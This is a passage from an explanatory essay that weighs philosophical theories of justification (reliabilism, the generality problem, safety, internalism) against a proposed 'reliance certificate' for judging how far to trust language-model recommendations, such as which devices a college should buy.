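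In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this theory, known as process reliabilism, to computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that people can trust a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms generally and argues that reliability depends on both an algorithm's past record and how it would tend to perform. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives people defeasible reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can override.

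Reliabilism therefore supports using benchmark scores, and a college could reasonably follow a model with a good record of purchasing advice. But to compile that record, someone would have to know which past recommendations were good. Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the assumptions, is more practical here because it doesn't require an answer key. The reliance certificate is a similar check.

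Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Goldman himself raised. A single act of forming a belief happens only once, so only a type of process can be right, say, 80 percent of the time, and every such act belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of a woman named Smith who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyesight, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ widely in reliability. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" until reliabilists specify which type counts.

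They required a solution to follow a general principle instead of choosing a type case by case, to give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to avoid bringing in another standard, such as the quality of the evidence. They found none that met all three conditions. Everyday categories, for example, are too broad, because a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

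For language models, this is the reference class problem again. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs to solve the generality problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*.

### Safety and the stopped clock

Another approach is to consider what could easily have happened in the particular case. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock that shows noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, because the clock would have been wrong a few minutes earlier or later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that such cases led several philosophers to argue that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely.

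The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes between local reliability, which concerns situations close to the one in question, and global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a method. Safety is a form of local reliability, whereas a benchmark score is evidence of global reliability.

Sosa (2005), in *Dreams and Skeptics*, applied safety to test results and instrument readings as well as beliefs. He also allowed for readings that are safe only under a certain condition. Suppose a faulty clock runs for only a few seconds at a time and ticks only while running. Someone who trusts it because they hear it ticking can learn the time from it, but someone who would have trusted it anyway cannot. Conditional warrant works similarly. A college that buys laptops after checking that it has few art students is like the person who listens for the ticking.

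Vardi and Sedoc drew on Sosa and other philosophers for the idea that support is stronger when it persists across more situations. But the certificate tests whether an answer would have been different, which doesn't show that it is safe in the philosophical sense of not being easily false. A stopped clock would pass tier 0 with no reversals because it always shows the same time, even though that time is usually wrong.

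### Stable but wrong

A model can also be consistently wrong. Suppose a company asks which of two candidates to hire, and the model always favours graduates of famous universities, even for jobs where the university makes no difference. Its recommendation might stay the same under every rewording, refinement and extension, and so get strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that repeated testing can't correct a systematic error. They suggest that organisations first try a model on varied questions and watch for a model that gets nearly the same category every time. They also found that more capable models' results matched the experts' expected order more closely. These are sensible precautions, but a model could do well on varied questions and still be biased about universities. Testing for the suspected bias directly, by changing only the university's name in the application, would be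 more effective. Vardi and Sedoc encourage organisations to add variations based on their own knowledge, which could include this one.

The comparison with human consensus can't rule out stable errors either, because the formula doesn't account for which option people chose. If all 20 people preferred laptops and a model steadily recommended tablets, the result would support the certificate. People can also disagree about questions with a fairly clear answer. One of the 100 questions was whether coal or solar power has a greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Coal does, but the consensus was only 0.27. On this question, the recommendations of five models had basic warrant, and those of the other two had conditional warrant.

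Vardi and Sedoc expected people to agree more when a recommendation has wider support, since people often imagine different situations when they read the same question. For example, someone who knows an engineering student may picture a different buyer from someone whose child is in high school. The correlation supports that idea but doesn't show whether the recommendations are right, and Vardi and Sedoc don't treat consensus as a measure of truth.

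### Which variations are reasonable?

The definitions of basic and strong warrant refer to every "reasonable" refinement or extension, but Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. They argue that philosophers have built useful theories on similarly undefined notions, such as how close one possible situation is to another. They do require people to decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives it.

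That rule prevents people from dismissing a variation just because it changes the answer, but it doesn't settle which variations to include. Almost any advice fails in some specific case. Advice that students should buy a laptop fails for those who already own one, and if that counts as a reasonable refinement, the advice has at most conditional warrant. A philosopher can leave such cases open, but a company issuing a certificate has to choose its questions, and that choice can determine which category the advice falls into.

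Philosophers disagree about how much error safety allows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson's version allows no error in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard's allows a few in situations that are somewhat less close. The certificate's one-reversal rule resembles Williamson's version. A rule that allowed occasional reversals would be less sensitive to a single odd question.

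Vardi and Sedoc tested how much the choice of variations matters by having GPT-5.4-mini write a new set under different instructions. The correlation with consensus remained significant for all six models but ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, so it must have fallen for at least three of the five models in both tests.

Results also vary between models. One question was whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more when estimating a project's total cost. GPT-5.4-mini's recommendation had strong warrant, Llama 3.3 70B's had basic warrant, Claude Sonnet 4.6's had conditional warrant, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had none. In Vardi and Sedoc's theory, warrant belongs to the recommendation and doesn't depend on the model. If all four models recommended the same option, at most one of these certificates is right.

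### Reasons that a person can examine

Some philosophers object to relying on any test that treats the model as a black box. Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. *Internalism Defended*, by Feldman and Conee, collects several definitions of this view. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models can pass on information reliably but argues that they can't supply reflective justification, which requires understanding why something is true. Hila warns that if people hand this work over to models, they will understand less of what they believe. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly worry that fluent answers give users a feeling of knowing without the work of judging.

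On this view, a strong certificate isn't enough. For example, a college purchasing officer who has to defend a choice of laptops needs a better argument than that the model kept recommending them.

When there is no answer key, one alternative is to evaluate the model's explanations. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues propose rating them on qualities such as soundness, completeness and clarity. They combine the ratings into a measure of the whole system's performance, so someone with one recommendation would need the rating of that explanation. A good explanation may still accompany a bad answer, and as Vardi and Sedoc note, a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

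The certificate doesn't explain a recommendation, but its individual results can help a person find reasons. If the model switches to tablets for art students, the purchasing officer may realise that these students need to draw on the screen. The officer can then judge how much that matters at the college, without having to trust the model or the category.

### From 100 questions to one purchase

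The evidence for the categories is itself an average. The correlations cover 100 questions, and the comparison with experts covers 40. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the category differed from the experts' on two questions in five. A college with a conditional certificate can't tell from these figures whether the category is right for its own question, and purchasing questions may differ from the ones in the study.

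Vardi and Sedoc accept that nobody can directly verify the category of a single recommendation, so they advise against using the certificate as a rule for action. It may be enough for a cheap, easily reversed decision, but an expensive or permanent one calls for further checks. They also call for studies that compare decisions made with the certificate against an independent measure of quality. The college could run a small version of such a study by lending laptops to one class and tablets to another for a term before it buys 2,000 of either.
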